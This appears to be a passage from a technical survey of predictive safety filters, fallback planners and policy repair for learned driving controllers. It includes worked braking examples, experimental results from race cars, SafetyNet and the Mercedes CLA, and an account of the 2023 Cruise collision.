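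Triggers that do not rely on uncertainty also have mixed results. In *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), a monitor compares a perception network's output with written rules for how the network should behave. It caught 29 of 31 failures in difficult simulated conditions and raised no false alarms in 100 normal runs, but it can only catch violations of rules that someone has written. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors that check whether a driving network's planned path matches its stated reasoning. One group flagged 5 or 6 of 9 unsafe plans but also 28 to 44 of 91 safe ones, so at best about one alarm in six was justified.

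How much false alarms matter depends on the fallback. If an MPC with working sensors takes over, a false alarm uses some extra computation and may slow the car a little. If the only fallback is to brake, every false alarm causes an unnecessary stop, which can cause a collision on a busy road.

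## Correcting a learned policy at every step

A fallback triggered by an uncertainty threshold can take over too late, and it then replaces the network entirely. A predictive safety filter is meant to avoid both problems by using a model to check each action before the system carries it out, and changing unsafe actions only as much as necessary. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, developed the method for policies that learn by trial and error. It works equally well for a human driver, because the safety argument doesn't depend on where the proposed action comes from.

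### The closest action that leaves a safe plan

Let u_net be the network's proposal. At every step, the filter solves

minimise ‖u₀ − u_net‖

over all plans u₀, …, uₙ₋₁ that meet three conditions:

- Each state follows from the one before it according to the model, xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ).
- Every state and action in the plan respects the constraints.
- The plan ends in the terminal set, xₙ ∈ Ω.

The filter applies u₀ and solves the problem again at the next step. If the network's action can begin a plan that meets the conditions, the minimum cost is zero and the filter applies the action unchanged. The conditions are the same as in ordinary MPC, but the cost has no terms for target, speed or comfort. The actions after u₀ only have to satisfy the conditions. Wabersich and Zeilinger point out that keeping a system safe is generally easier than controlling it well, and the filter leaves controlling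 it well to the network.

With an exact model and a terminal set that its controller κ never leaves, the problem always has a solution once it has had one, by the usual argument for recursive feasibility. Wabersich and Zeilinger accept a weaker terminal set, in which κ must respect the constraints for ever but may lead out of Ω. The full problem can then lose its solution from one step to the next, so their algorithm has three stages:

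1. Solve the problem with the full horizon n. If there is a solution, apply its first action.
2. If there is none, and the last success was j steps ago, solve the problem with horizon n − j. The unused part of the last successful plan is a solution, so at least one exists.
3. If the shortened horizon has reached zero, the system is in Ω. Apply κ until the full problem has a solution again.

Suppose plans have 20 steps and the last success was at step 100. The filter then plans 19 steps ahead at step 101 and 10 steps ahead at step 110, and it switches to κ at step 120. Until then, it chooses the plan of the reduced length whose first action is closest to the network's proposal, so it may depart from the old plan.

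### Braking from 41 metres

Take the braking car at 20 m/s with a gap of 41 m, one metre more than its stopping distance, and a network that proposes no braking. After another 0.1 s at full speed the gap would be 39 m, but the car would still need 40 m to stop. The filter therefore has to change the action. If the car brakes at a for 0.1 s, its speed falls to 20 − 0.1a and the gap to 39 + 0.005a. The new state is in Ω if

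39 + 0.005a ≥ (20 − 0.1a)²/10

The smallest a that satisfies this is about 2.5 m/s². A fallback that switched to the emergency plan would brake at 5 m/s².

The gentler action uses up the spare metre, leaving the car at 19.75 m/s with a gap of 39.01 m, exactly its stopping distance. If the network still proposes no braking, the filter has to brake at 5 m/s² from then on, and the car stops touching the obstacle. Full braking from the start would have left a gap of one metre. The filter makes the smallest change at each step, but the resulting change over the whole manoeuvre may not be the smallest or safest.

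With no margin left, small modelling errors matter. If the brakes then deliver 4.9 m/s² instead of 5, the car hits the obstacle at about 2.8 m/s. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore also give a robust version, which tightens the limits more for later steps of the plan because prediction errors accumulate. At step i, it reduces each limit by the fraction

εᵢ = ε (1 − √ρⁱ) / (1 − √ρ)

where ε allows for the error of a single step and ρ, a number below 1, describes how well feedback can correct a deviation. For a simulated pendulum, they used ε = 0.02, ρ = 0.99 and plans of 20 steps. The limits shrink by 2% at the first planned step and by 38% at the last.

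Their theorem states that, for any such tightening, the system will respect its constraints at all times with a chosen probability if the model error is small enough and the first problem has a solution. They found suitable numbers for the pendulum through repeated simulation. The filtered policy learned to swing the pendulum upright in eight attempts, a total of 30 seconds, and stayed within the angle limits, which the unfiltered policy broke.

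If an error is larger than the tightening allows, the filter can still have no solution. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second problem with soft constraints, which always has a solution and steers the system back towards states where the filter works. This is useful if the limit is a lane marking, which a car can cross and return from, but not if it is an obstacle.

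### A filter on a miniature race car

In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) tested the method on a 1/28-scale remote-controlled car on a track 0.8 m wide. They describe this as the first experimental use of a predictive safety filter on a complex and fast nonlinear system. The filter corrects steering and throttle 80 times a second and plans 60 steps ahead, or 0.75 s. Its main constraint keeps the car's two front corners inside the track. A motion-capture system measures the car's position, and a laptop does the computing.

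A race car should not have to plan for a standstill, so the terminal set consists of states from which a simple controller can follow the centre line at constant speed. Tearle and colleagues computed it in three steps:

1. For 21 curvatures, from a left bend of 0.4 m radius to an equally tight right bend, find the steering, throttle and sliding motion with which the car drives steadily along the centre line.
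2. Find one linear controller and the largest ellipsoid of deviations from steady driving that this controller never leaves, according to linear approximations of the car's motion at all 21 curvatures.
3. Search the full nonlinear model for a state and a curvature at which the controller does lead out of the ellipsoid. If the search finds one, shrink the ellipsoid and repeat.

They ran the final search 1,000 times from random starting points and found no such state. This is good evidence that the set is valid, though this kind of search can miss an exception.

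The guarantee is weaker on the track than in theory. The terminal set is valid along a bend of constant curvature but not strictly valid where one segment meets the next, although Tearle and colleagues observed that the controller handles these transitions in practice. They also made the track edges and the terminal set soft constraints so that the optimiser would always return a solution. This filter does not allow for modelling errors either. The evidence that the car stays on the track therefore has to come from the experiments.

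In the first experiment, a person drove with a joystick. The filter hardly changed the commands while the driver drove sensibly. When the driver then deliberately failed to steer round corners or swerved towards the wall, the filter changed both steering and throttle. The car stayed on the track throughout the lap.

The second experiment used MPC as both teacher and fallback. A small network learned to race by DAgger from an MPC that maximises progress along the track, and a separate MPC served as the network's safety filter. The teacher labelled the recorded states afterwards, so it could plan further ahead than any MPC running on the track. The filter also kept the car safe while the network retrained. In the similar training of the AutoRally car, a person with a stop button provided that protection.

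In the first round, the network steered to cut corners and the filter intervened several times. By the fourth or fifth round (the text and the figure caption differ), the filter made almost no major interventions, and the car's path was closer to the teacher's. Tearle and colleagues show the size of each correction as a colour along the car's path but give no counts or averages, so we can't tell how much the need for correction fell or how often the car would have left the track without the filter. *Chronos and CRS* (2022) later included the same kind of filter in a software framework for another miniature car.

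### Drifting, overtaking and full-size cars

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues, 2025) applies a filter to a harder driving task, in which a simulated car drifts (slides sideways under control) through a bend with an initial speed of 60 km/h. A learned planner chooses the curvature the car should follow, the filter adjusts it, and an MPC converts it into steering and drive force. The filter plans ten steps ahead without a terminal set and treats the car's speed and sideways slip as constant.

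The filter was meant to keep the car within 1.5 m of the path. Early in training, it corrected the planner heavily, yet the car still ended up more than 5 m away, where the simulation stopped the run. The missing terminal set or the simplified model may have caused this. Later, the planner needed fewer corrections. With the trained planner and filter together, the car's average distance from the path was 26% smaller than with a planner trained and used without the filter.

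Other researchers avoid solving a long planning problem at every step. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, train a network to predict a safety margin V, the smallest distance to the limit that would occur if the system acted as well as possible from now on. For the braking car, V is the gap that full braking would leave, v²/10 less than the present gap. The filter then applies the action closest to the driver's for which

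dV/dt ≥ −γV

so that the margin may shrink quickly while it is large but only slowly when it is small. At 20 m/s and a gap of 41 m, V is 1 m and changes at a rate of −20 + 4a. With γ = 10 per second, the filter brakes at 2.5 m/s², as before. With γ = 2, it begins to brake at a gap of 50 m and increases the braking gradually. This avoids the sudden full braking of the earlier example.

Most randomly chosen states are clearly safe or clearly unsafe, so they give the network little information about the boundary between the two. Dallas and colleagues therefore calculate paths on which the car barely stays on the track, working backwards from the moment it touches the edge, and add these to the training data. With the added paths, the network learned faster and the filter failed less often. The filter takes about 3 ms per decision, and they validated it in experiments in which it shared control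 of a racing car with a human driver. Unlike an MPC filter, which computes a safe plan in real time, this filter relies on a network's estimate that a safe plan exists, so it intervenes too late if the network overestimates V.

*Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) also uses this kind of safety margin to filter actions, and adapts the margin to tyre grip. The researchers tested the filter in a full-size electric passenger car on a closed test area, with a professional driver told to leave the permitted corridor. Near the edge, the filter often had to steer in the opposite direction rather than just weaken the driver's command, so the closest safe action can be far from the proposed one.

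In the hardware test, the filter kept the car in the corridor even when the researchers gave the filter a somewhat wrong grip value. In simulation, the first failures occurred at grip settings of 0.72 and 1.12, which the researchers did not try in the car. The hardware test therefore supports the middle of the simulated safe range but not its edges.

Filters can also keep a car safe but hinder its task. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) compares three filters in simulated races between one-tenth-scale cars, with 1,000 races for each. A filter that only avoided danger kept 98.2% of races safe, but the car got stuck behind slower opponents and overtook only once per race on average. A second filter, which also accounted for whether the car could get ahead, allowed 3.6 overtakes per race but kept only 56.8% of races safe. The paper's own filter, which also accounts for whether the car can stay ahead,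 allowed 9.6 overtakes per race and kept 98.0% of races safe, which is still well short of the guarantee in the original theory.

### Retraining a network on the corrections

Each time the fallback intervenes, it replaces an action that failed its safety check with one that passed. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) uses these replacement actions as training data. Its safety controller is an MPC without a cost function. The controller searches for any sequence of actions that begins with the network's action and keeps the next T states safe. If it finds one, the network's action is applied. If not, it searches again without fixing the first action, and applies the first action of the sequence it finds. The controller has no terminal set, so it can approve an action after which a violation is unavoidable but more than T steps away.

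The simplest repair resembles DAgger, except that the safety controller stays active and the network trains on the actions actually applied. The rounds continue until the safety controller no longer intervenes. This can spoil behaviour that was fine before. Zhou and colleagues therefore look for the safe policy that differs least from the original:

minimise Σ ‖π_new(xₜ) − π_old(xₜ)‖² subject to φ(xₜ) ≤ 0 at every step

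Here π_old and π_new are the networks before and after the repair, xₜ are the states that the new one visits, and φ is positive in unsafe states. The difficulty is that the first part depends on the network's weights and the second on the car's path. Their algorithm deals with this by changing the paths first:

1. Use the simple repair to obtain a safe policy, and record its paths.
2. With the model, adjust the states and actions along each path so that the actions come closer to the original network's while every state remains safe.
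3. Retrain the network on the adjusted paths.
4. Use the simple repair again to remove any new interventions. Return to step 2 until the difference from the original network stops shrinking.

Zhou and colleagues support this approach with a bound on the cost of interventions. If a run has H steps that each cost between 0 and 1, and ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ are the probabilities of at least one, two and three interventions in a run, the extra cost is at most

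ε₁H + ε₂(H − 1) + ε₃H(H − 1)/2

They conclude that the cost can grow with the square of H. But their systems are deterministic, so a run in which the safety controller never intervenes is the same as it would be without the controller. Only a fraction ε₁ of runs can differ, each by at most H, so the extra cost cannot exceed ε₁H. The experiments give a better reason to change the network as little as possible.

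In the first experiment, a simulated car with a weak engine has to drive back and forth to climb out of a valley. The original network needed 83.8 steps on average but always arrived above a speed limit introduced afterwards. The simple repair raised the average to 89.3 steps, and the least-change repair raised it to 84.9. With the least-change repair, the car kept to the limit in every run and the safety controller never intervened.

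In the second experiment, a network that had learned from human driving steered a car round a roundabout at 8 m/s in a driving simulator. The researchers removed all grip from one patch of road, as if it were icy. If the car left its lane, the safety controller had to bring it back within five seconds.

| Controller | Average distance from lane centre | Average speed | Lowest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
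| Original network, no ice | 0.27 m | 8.0 m/s | 7.1 m/s |
| Original network | 1.7 m | 8.0 m/s | 5.2 m/s |
| Original network with safety controller | 0.81 m | 7.1 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| Simple repair | 1.1 m | 7.5 m/s | 2.4 m/s |
| Least-change repair | 0.63 m | 7.9 m/s | 5.2 m/s |

After the least-change repair, the network recovered from the skid by itself and drove better than the original network did with the safety controller. When the researchers removed the ice, this repaired network stayed in its lane, while the network from the simple repair still steered inwards where the ice had been and briefly crossed the inner edge of the lane.

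The simple repair took five rounds to eliminate interventions in the driving test, and the least-change repair took another 25. Zhou and colleagues do not report the initial number of interventions, so the size of the reduction is unknown. Each round had only ten runs, and ten runs without an intervention are compatible with a true intervention rate of up to 26% per run. The evidence may be even weaker than that, because all the runs began at the same line and crossed the same ice, and no test placed the ice elsewhere.

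Reducing interventions is important in practice because the safety controller is too slow to drive a car in real time. It took 390 ms on average to make a decision, 13 times the 30 ms between the simulated car's commands, while the network took 0.3 ms. A real car would have travelled about 3 m while it waited. Repair makes such delays rarer, but the car would still depend on the slow controller in an unfamiliar situation.

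### Dependence on the filter

A policy that learns by trial and error while a filter corrects its actions may never learn to act safely on its own. Suppose the braking car's network trains this way and earns a reward for speed. If the network never proposes braking, the filter brakes at the last possible moment, which maximizes the reward. Without the filter, the same network would drive into the obstacle at 20 m/s.

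Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured this effect with a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. A predictive safety filter corrected its actions during training, and the reward at each step fell by

α × ‖proposed action − corrected action‖²

A larger α more strongly encourages the policy to propose safe actions itself. Five policies were trained for each setting and tested from 100 starting states, with and without the filter. The highest possible score was 250.

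| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

Policies trained with a small penalty depended almost completely on the filter. The setting that scored best with the filter, α = 1, lost 85% of its score without it. At α = 10, the average score was the same with and without the filter, and 3.4 points below the best filtered score. However, the scores varied much more without the filter (a standard deviation of 50 instead of 14). Anyone who trains a policy with a filter could include a penalty of this size as a precaution, even if they plan to keep the filter.

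All the policies, even those that scored well, broke the constraints when the filter was off, though those trained with larger penalties did so less often. This is partly because the position limits were 5% smaller than the figure of eight, so a drone that followed the path exactly would cross them. With the filter on, there were no violations in the tests. During training, the drone violated constraints in about 0.2% of steps with the filter and in 67% to 83% without it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that the filter should remain in place even after training with a penalty.

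*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training behind a filter does not lower the performance a policy can eventually reach, as long as the filter is permissive enough. Its experimental results are consistent with this. The finding is a good reason to train with a filter that will stay in place during use, but it does not justify removing the filter after training.

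A network's dependence on the filter also varies with the source of its training examples. In the racing experiment by Tearle and colleagues, the network learned the teacher's action for each state regardless of what the filter did, so relying on the filter gave it no advantage in training. Policy repair trains the network on the corrections themselves. Both methods should produce less dependence than a reward that ignores corrections. In the runs that needed no intervention, the repaired networks would have driven the same way without the filter. Tearle and colleagues did not report a test of their network without the filter.

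Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues suggest leaving out the filter for drifting after sufficient training when computing time is short. Their reward did not penalize corrections, and they did not test the trained planner without the filter. The corrections shrank during training, but in the drone study even policies that scored no worse without the filter still broke the constraints.

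## Fallback planners in cars on public roads

A safety filter on a race track only has to keep the car inside a fixed boundary. On a public road, many obstacles move, and a plan that is safe now can become unsafe when another driver brakes or turns. A fallback planner for traffic therefore needs both a model of the car and a prediction of what other people may do.

Some of these fallbacks solve a constrained optimisation problem, as MPC does. Others choose from a short list of ready-made manoeuvres, such as braking in the lane or swerving, or apply fixed rules that forbid certain actions. Researchers usually explain which method they use, but car companies often don't.

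### Planning for everything others might do

Christian Pek and Matthias Althoff (2020), in *Fail-safe motion planning for online verification of autonomous vehicles using convex optimization*, use an optimisation of the MPC type. Their method, fail-safe planning, can check the trajectory of any planner, learned or not:

1. For every road user nearby, compute the whole region that they could reach in the next few seconds under stated assumptions, such as limits on their speed and acceleration.
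2. Look for an emergency manoeuvre that branches off after the first part of the proposed trajectory, avoids all these regions and ends in a safe state, such as a standstill.
3. If there is one, drive the first part of the trajectory and store the manoeuvre.
4. If there is none, carry out the manoeuvre stored in the previous round.

The stored manoeuvre has the same function as the leftover plan in the proof of recursive feasibility. It remains valid as long as other road users keep to the assumptions.

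Suppose a car follows another, both travelling at 20 m/s, and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 40 m to stop. If the car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s², it travels at least 25 m before it stops, and a gap of 15 m is enough (plus 2 m for every 0.1 s of delay before the following car brakes). But if the car in front hits a stationary lorry and stops almost at once, a following car that kept only the 15 m gap will hit it at nearly 16 m/s. The guarantee doesn't cover this case because it holds only if the car in front slows at no more than 8 m/s².

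A planner that allows for every movement other drivers could make would hardly ever be able to overtake. A driver in the next lane who can accelerate sideways at 2 m/s² could be 1 m to either side after one second and 4 m after two, which is more than the width of a lane. Designers can narrow these reachable regions by assuming that others obey traffic rules, but then the guarantee holds only if they do. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) instead uses reachable regions learned while the car drives.

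### A fail-safe imitator in recorded traffic

Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, combined this idea with a network that imitates human drivers. During training, a second network tries to distinguish the learner's driving from recorded human driving, and the learner adjusts to make that harder. A safety layer then checks each action a that the learner proposes in state s. It counts as safe if

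w(s, a) = min over own plans ( max over others' behaviour ( max over time d ) ) ≤ 0

where d is minus the distance to the nearest vehicle or road edge. In words, the car must have at least one way to continue that avoids a collision even if everyone else behaves as badly as the assumptions allow.

The system tries only an emergency brake and evasive manoeuvres, and checks them against rectangles that cover everywhere the other vehicles could be. This fallback therefore searches a list instead of solving an MPC problem. Geiger and Straehle credit Pek and Althoff with observing that a few candidates are often enough. With a short list, the layer may reject a safe action, but it never accepts an unsafe one if its assumptions hold.

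The layer also has to handle infinitely many possible actions, since each combines a forward and a sideways acceleration. It divides them into boxes and checks each box with a single test. If w changes by at most γ per unit of acceleration and equals −m at the centre, every action within m/γ of the centre is safe. With a margin m of 3 metres and γ = 6, this covers actions within 0.5 m/s² of the centre. The layer leaves actions in safe boxes unchanged and moves others to the nearest safe box. If no box passes, the car follows its stored fallback manoeuvre.

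Geiger and Straehle tested the system on drone footage of about 1,500 car journeys, each roughly 20 seconds long, on a straight section of motorway. In each simulation, they replaced one driver with the network and replayed the other cars as recorded. The table gives results for a simple version of the policy, then for a more flexible one.

| Training and use | Crashed or left the road | Average distance from the human driver's path over 4 s |
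|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 13%, 11% | 0.47 m, 0.44 m |
| No safety layer, penalty for collisions in training | 22%, 11% | 0.48 m, 0.53 m |
| Safety layer added after training | 0%, 0% | 0.60 m, 0.59 m |
| Safety layer in training and use (better of two variants) | 0%, 0% | 0.59 m, 0.57 m |

The safety layer eliminated crashes even when the network had not trained with it. Geiger and Straehle prove that the imitation error grows at most in proportion to the length of the drive if the network trains with the layer, but can grow with the square of the length if the layer is added afterwards. A layer added afterwards might, for instance, push the car onto the hard shoulder, and the network would not have learned to return from there. In the experiment, however, the imitation errors differed by at most 2 cm.

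The absence of crashes in the test is weak evidence of safety. If the replayed drivers stayed within the assumed limits, the proof already rules out collisions with them, so the test mainly confirms that the drivers stayed within those limits and that the software worked. Even if the test set had included all 1,500 journeys, a result without crashes would be compatible with a true rate of one crash in 500 journeys, or about one every three hours of driving.

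The researchers also removed journeys that began in an unsafe state, as well as other vehicles once they were behind the car, so that none could hit it when it braked. They argue that a driver is not to blame for being hit from behind, and that a planner that guarded against deliberate rear-end collisions would classify most situations as unsafe. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but passengers can still be injured in a collision that is someone else's fault.

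### SafetyNet in San Francisco

Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, tested a learned planner with a fallback in city traffic. Their network trained on 300 hours of human driving. It receives the positions of other road users, the traffic lights and a map, and outputs a trajectory. A separate layer then checks this trajectory with fixed rules:

- The car must be physically able to follow it, within limits on acceleration, curvature and sudden changes in either.
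- It must obey stop signs, red lights and rights of way, and stay on the drivable surface.
- It must keep clear of the predicted positions of other road users, with enough distance and time to spare.

If the trajectory fails any check, the software generates alternatives along the lane that hold a speed, keep a distance or make an emergency stop. It discards those that fail the same checks and follows the remaining one closest to the network's trajectory. Its purpose is similar to that of a predictive safety filter, but it uses rules and a list of manoeuvres instead of MPC.

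Vitelli and colleagues compared the planner with and without this layer in simulations based on 80 hours of recorded driving.

| Events per 1,000 miles | Network alone | With fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The layer prevented 95% of collisions. Many of the network's errors were simple, such as cutting corners or treating buses and other large vehicles as if they were car-sized. More training data reduced collisions only slowly, but with the layer on, they stayed close to zero even for networks trained on less than 50 hours of data. However, the layer also made the car lag well behind the human driver's progress about 30% more often.

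The remaining 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles amount to one every 217 miles, or about one a week for someone who drives 12,000 miles a year. This is not an estimate of real crashes, because the simulation counted any approach within 5 cm of an object or the road boundary as a collision, and the other vehicles could brake for the car but not steer around it. The comparison between the two columns is more reliable than either number alone.

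Vitelli and colleagues then drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers on board. The fallback was in control about 7.9% of the time. This figure does not establish their conclusion that the network can drive safely over 90% of the time, because the fallback may have intervened unnecessarily in some cases and missed errors in others. They do not report how often the safety drivers took over. The distance is also short, and even 150 miles without a collision would be compatible with a true rate of up to 20 collisions per 1,000 miles, more than four times the simulated rate.

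In one simulated failure, the network's last accepted trajectory had taken the car close to the line dividing it from oncoming traffic. An oncoming vehicle then suddenly changed speed, and the fallback could no longer keep a comfortable distance. The failure shows that SafetyNet, although it makes the car much safer, does not guarantee recursive feasibility. It checks a trajectory against a prediction of what other road users will do, whereas fail-safe planning covers everything they could do within its assumptions. SafetyNet also accepts a trajectory without requiring that an escape remain available afterwards.

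### The second planner in the Mercedes-Benz CLA

NVIDIA supplies driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. In a blog post about the car's launch, NVIDIA describes two systems that run in parallel. An end-to-end AI model, which turns sensor data directly into a driving plan, does most of the driving, and a "classical safety stack" adds redundancy and guardrails. The car's driving system is Level 2, so a human driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary.

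The published accounts differ on what the classical stack does:

- **Supplying a fallback plan.** A product brief by NVIDIA (2025) contains a diagram with a conventional system of separate perception, prediction and planning modules beside the AI model. The labels indicate that the car follows either a "validated" plan from the model or a "fallback plan".
- **Competing with the AI model.** RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) describes a demonstration by Sarah Tariq, an NVIDIA vice president. The article reports that the car chooses the safer and more comfortable of two paths, which according to Tariq is usually the AI model's. TechDefused describes a "policy and safety evaluator" that decides which system is active. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that NVIDIA's chief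 executive, Jensen Huang, also listed such an evaluator.
- **Enforcing rules.** Ali Kani, who heads NVIDIA's automotive business, gave Ksenia Se of the newsletter Turing Post the example of a right turn at a red light. The AI model may see a gap in the traffic, but the classical stack blocks the turn where a sign forbids it. Tech Newsday's *Nvidia demonstrates hands-free driving system in Mercedes test ride* calls the whole classical stack rule-based.

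These accounts are compatible if rules reject some of the AI model's plans and a second planner supplies the replacement. But none names the algorithm that produces the replacement plan, which could come from an MPC, a list of manoeuvres or something else. Descriptions of Halos OS, NVIDIA's newer platform for robotaxis, are no more specific. AEEmobility's *NVIDIA Unveils Halos OS as a Security Platform for Robotaxis* mentions rule-based functions that keep AI models within defined limits, and Self Driving Cars 360 lists automatic emergency braking among them. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* refers only to "independent safety checks".

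There is independent evidence for parts of the system. Euro NCAP, a European crash-testing programme, gave the CLA five stars, and NVIDIA cites the award in support of the two-system design. The award covers the whole car's safety, including how well it protects people in a crash. The German testing company TÜV SÜD certified NVIDIA's development process and an operating system, and TÜV Rheinland assessed the driving software against United Nations requirements for complex electronics. Unlike SafetyNet's comparison with and without the fallback, none of these assessments measured how many of the AI model's errors the classical stack catches.

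Journalists have tried the assistant, but each on only a few drives. In October 2026, La Rocco reported in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* that it handled manoeuvring lorries, cargo bikes and roadworks without driver intervention. It also made one right turn so quickly that a cyclist had to swerve around the car. The classical stack must have either accepted that turn or chosen it. Se noticed unnecessary braking and brief hesitation on a drive in San Francisco.

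At Level 2, the driver is the final fallback, but a Level 4 car has to handle its own failures within the area and conditions it is designed for. NVIDIA's *Self-Driving Safety Report* explains that such a car must keep operating safely until it reaches a "minimal risk condition", such as a stop at the side of the road. NVIDIA (2026) plans to launch robotaxis with Uber in Los Angeles and San Francisco in the first half of 2027. In those cars, the classical stack will have to work without a driver to correct it.

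### When planner and fallback miss the same thing

A fallback planner cannot avoid a pedestrian who has not been detected. In SafetyNet, the network and the checking layer rely on the same perception system, so if it misses a pedestrian, the network may plan a path through them and the layer will approve it. The simulation could not reveal this failure because it was built from recorded perception output. A pedestrian whom the sensors missed on the original drive was also missing from the simulation, so the car could drive through that spot without a recorded collision. The 95% reduction therefore applies only to collisions with things the system had detected.

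Fail-safe planning has the same weakness. It predicts the regions other road users may occupy from their detected positions, so it predicts no region for a missed car unless it treats every area it cannot see as possibly occupied.

A fallback can help much less when it shares causes of failure with the learned planner. Suppose the planner and its fallback each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. But if a tenth of the misses had a common cause, such as glare in a camera that both use, both would fail about once in 10,000 encounters, 100 times as often. Improving the fallback's planning algorithm would not change this rate.

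The CLA has some protection against such failures. It has 10 cameras, five radars and 12 ultrasonic sensors, according to Edmunds' *Mercedes' New AI-Powered Driving Assistant Could Change City Driving Forever*, so a radar may detect what a camera misses. But all the sensors feed one central computer, and RoboHorizon reports that both driving systems run on a single chip. NVIDIA claims redundancy in sensing as well as planning, which may mean that the classical stack interprets the sensor data with its own software. That would help when the AI model misreads a clear image, but not when the image contains no useful information.

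Mercedes plans more separation for an S-Class robotaxi. IT-Online's *At 140 years old, Mercedes-Benz unveils Nvidia-powered S-Class* (2026) describes redundant computers and a combination of cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. This should reduce shared failures, since darkness affects lidar much less than cameras. Heavy rain or a large lorry in front can still obstruct several kinds of sensor at once.

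### The Cruise collision of October 2023

A car that stops in traffic may be hit from behind on a motorway or block an ambulance in a junction, yet emergency manoeuvres often end with the car at a standstill, and most planners treat this as safe. Designers of driverless cars therefore often have the car pull over after a problem, although moving can also be more dangerous than stopping in place.

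On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car braked but hit her too, and stopped. It then pulled over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 6 m (20 feet) at up to 12 km/h. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes. Their report of January 2024 found that the car had wrongly classified the collision as an impact from the side. The software was designed to move the car out of the traffic lane after such an impact. A side camera captured the woman's legs, but the car did not identify or track them as a person.

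The error was in the car's assessment of what had happened, not in MPC, so the car carried out the manoeuvre intended for a side impact. A planner with a proof of recursive feasibility would have made the same mistake given the same information, because no constraint would have represented the woman under the car.

The case also affects how designers should choose a terminal set. Stopping was safe for this car only if it then stayed still, and pulling over to the side of the road was safe only if the way there was clear. The better choice depended on a fact that the car had failed to recognise. In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. In its filing with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the company said the fault was in the collision detection system, which could make a car pull over when it should have stayed where it was.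 The revised software was to keep the car stationary in such cases.

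## Checking the network's plan against a stored safe plan

Fail-safe planning for road traffic keeps the last safe manoeuvre in reserve while the software searches for the next one. Hose and colleagues also keep a safe plan in reserve, but they replace the search with a neural network trained on an MPC. The network outputs a plan of n actions, and the system simulates this plan once to check whether it is safe. The network has to supply a whole plan because the safety of a single action depends on what can follow it. The predictive safety filter instead finds a continuation by optimising at every step.

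### The algorithm line by line

Before the system starts, it needs one plan that meets all the constraints and ends in the terminal set Ω. This is the first safe candidate plan. The computer then repeats these lines at every step:

1. Measure the state x.
2. Run the network on x to obtain a plan of n actions.
3. Simulate the plan from x with the model. Check that every action and every predicted state respects the constraints and that the final state is in Ω.
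4. If the plan passes, compare its cost J with that of the safe candidate, and adopt the cheaper of the two.
5. If the plan fails, adopt the safe candidate.
6. Apply the first action of the adopted plan.
7. Remove that action from the adopted plan, and add at the end the action that the simple controller κ would take in the plan's final state. The result is the safe candidate for the next step.

Line 3 keeps the system safe, and Hose and colleagues note that any plan that passes this line would be safe to apply. Line 4 is there to make the system reach its target.

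In the braking example, the car is travelling at 20 m/s and each plan has ten 0.1 s steps. At a gap of 45 m, the network plans to hold speed for one step and then brake fully. After the first step, the car has 43 m left and needs 40 m to stop. At the end of the plan, it is travelling at 15.5 m/s with a gap of 27 m and needs 24 m to stop, so the plan ends in Ω and passes. The safe candidate from the previous step is to brake fully at once. If the cost of each step is the square of the shortfall from 20 m/s, and there is no terminal cost, the network's plan has a total cost of 51 and the safe candidate 71.25, so the car holds its speed for this step.

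At a gap of 41 m, the same plan fails, because after the first step the car would have 39 m left and need 40 m to stop. Only the test for Ω detects this. The plan passes the check on the gap, since it ends with the car still 23 m from the obstacle, but the car would then need 24 m to stop. The car therefore follows the safe candidate and brakes fully. If it keeps to that plan, it stops one metre short of the obstacle. In the same position, the predictive safety filter braked at only 2.5 m/s², because it could search for the smallest sufficient change.

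The check can also reject a plan whose first action is harmless. Suppose at 45 m the network had instead planned to hold speed for the whole second. That plan ends at 20 m/s with a gap of 25 m, so it fails and the car brakes fully. Holding speed for just 0.1 s would have been safe, and a predictive safety filter would have allowed it. The check takes less computation than the filter, but it requires the network to get the whole plan right, including actions the car may never carry out.

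### Safety without an accurate network

The proof that the constraints always hold is by induction. If the safe candidate is valid at some step, meaning that it meets all the constraints from the present state and ends in Ω, then the adopted plan is also valid, because it is either the candidate or a network plan that passed the same test. By the argument for recursive feasibility, if the model is exact, the rest of the adopted plan plus one action of κ is a valid candidate for the next step. The first candidate is valid by assumption, so every later one is too.

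The proof does not depend on whether a plan comes from an optimiser or a network, how the network was trained, or how far its plans are from the MPC's.

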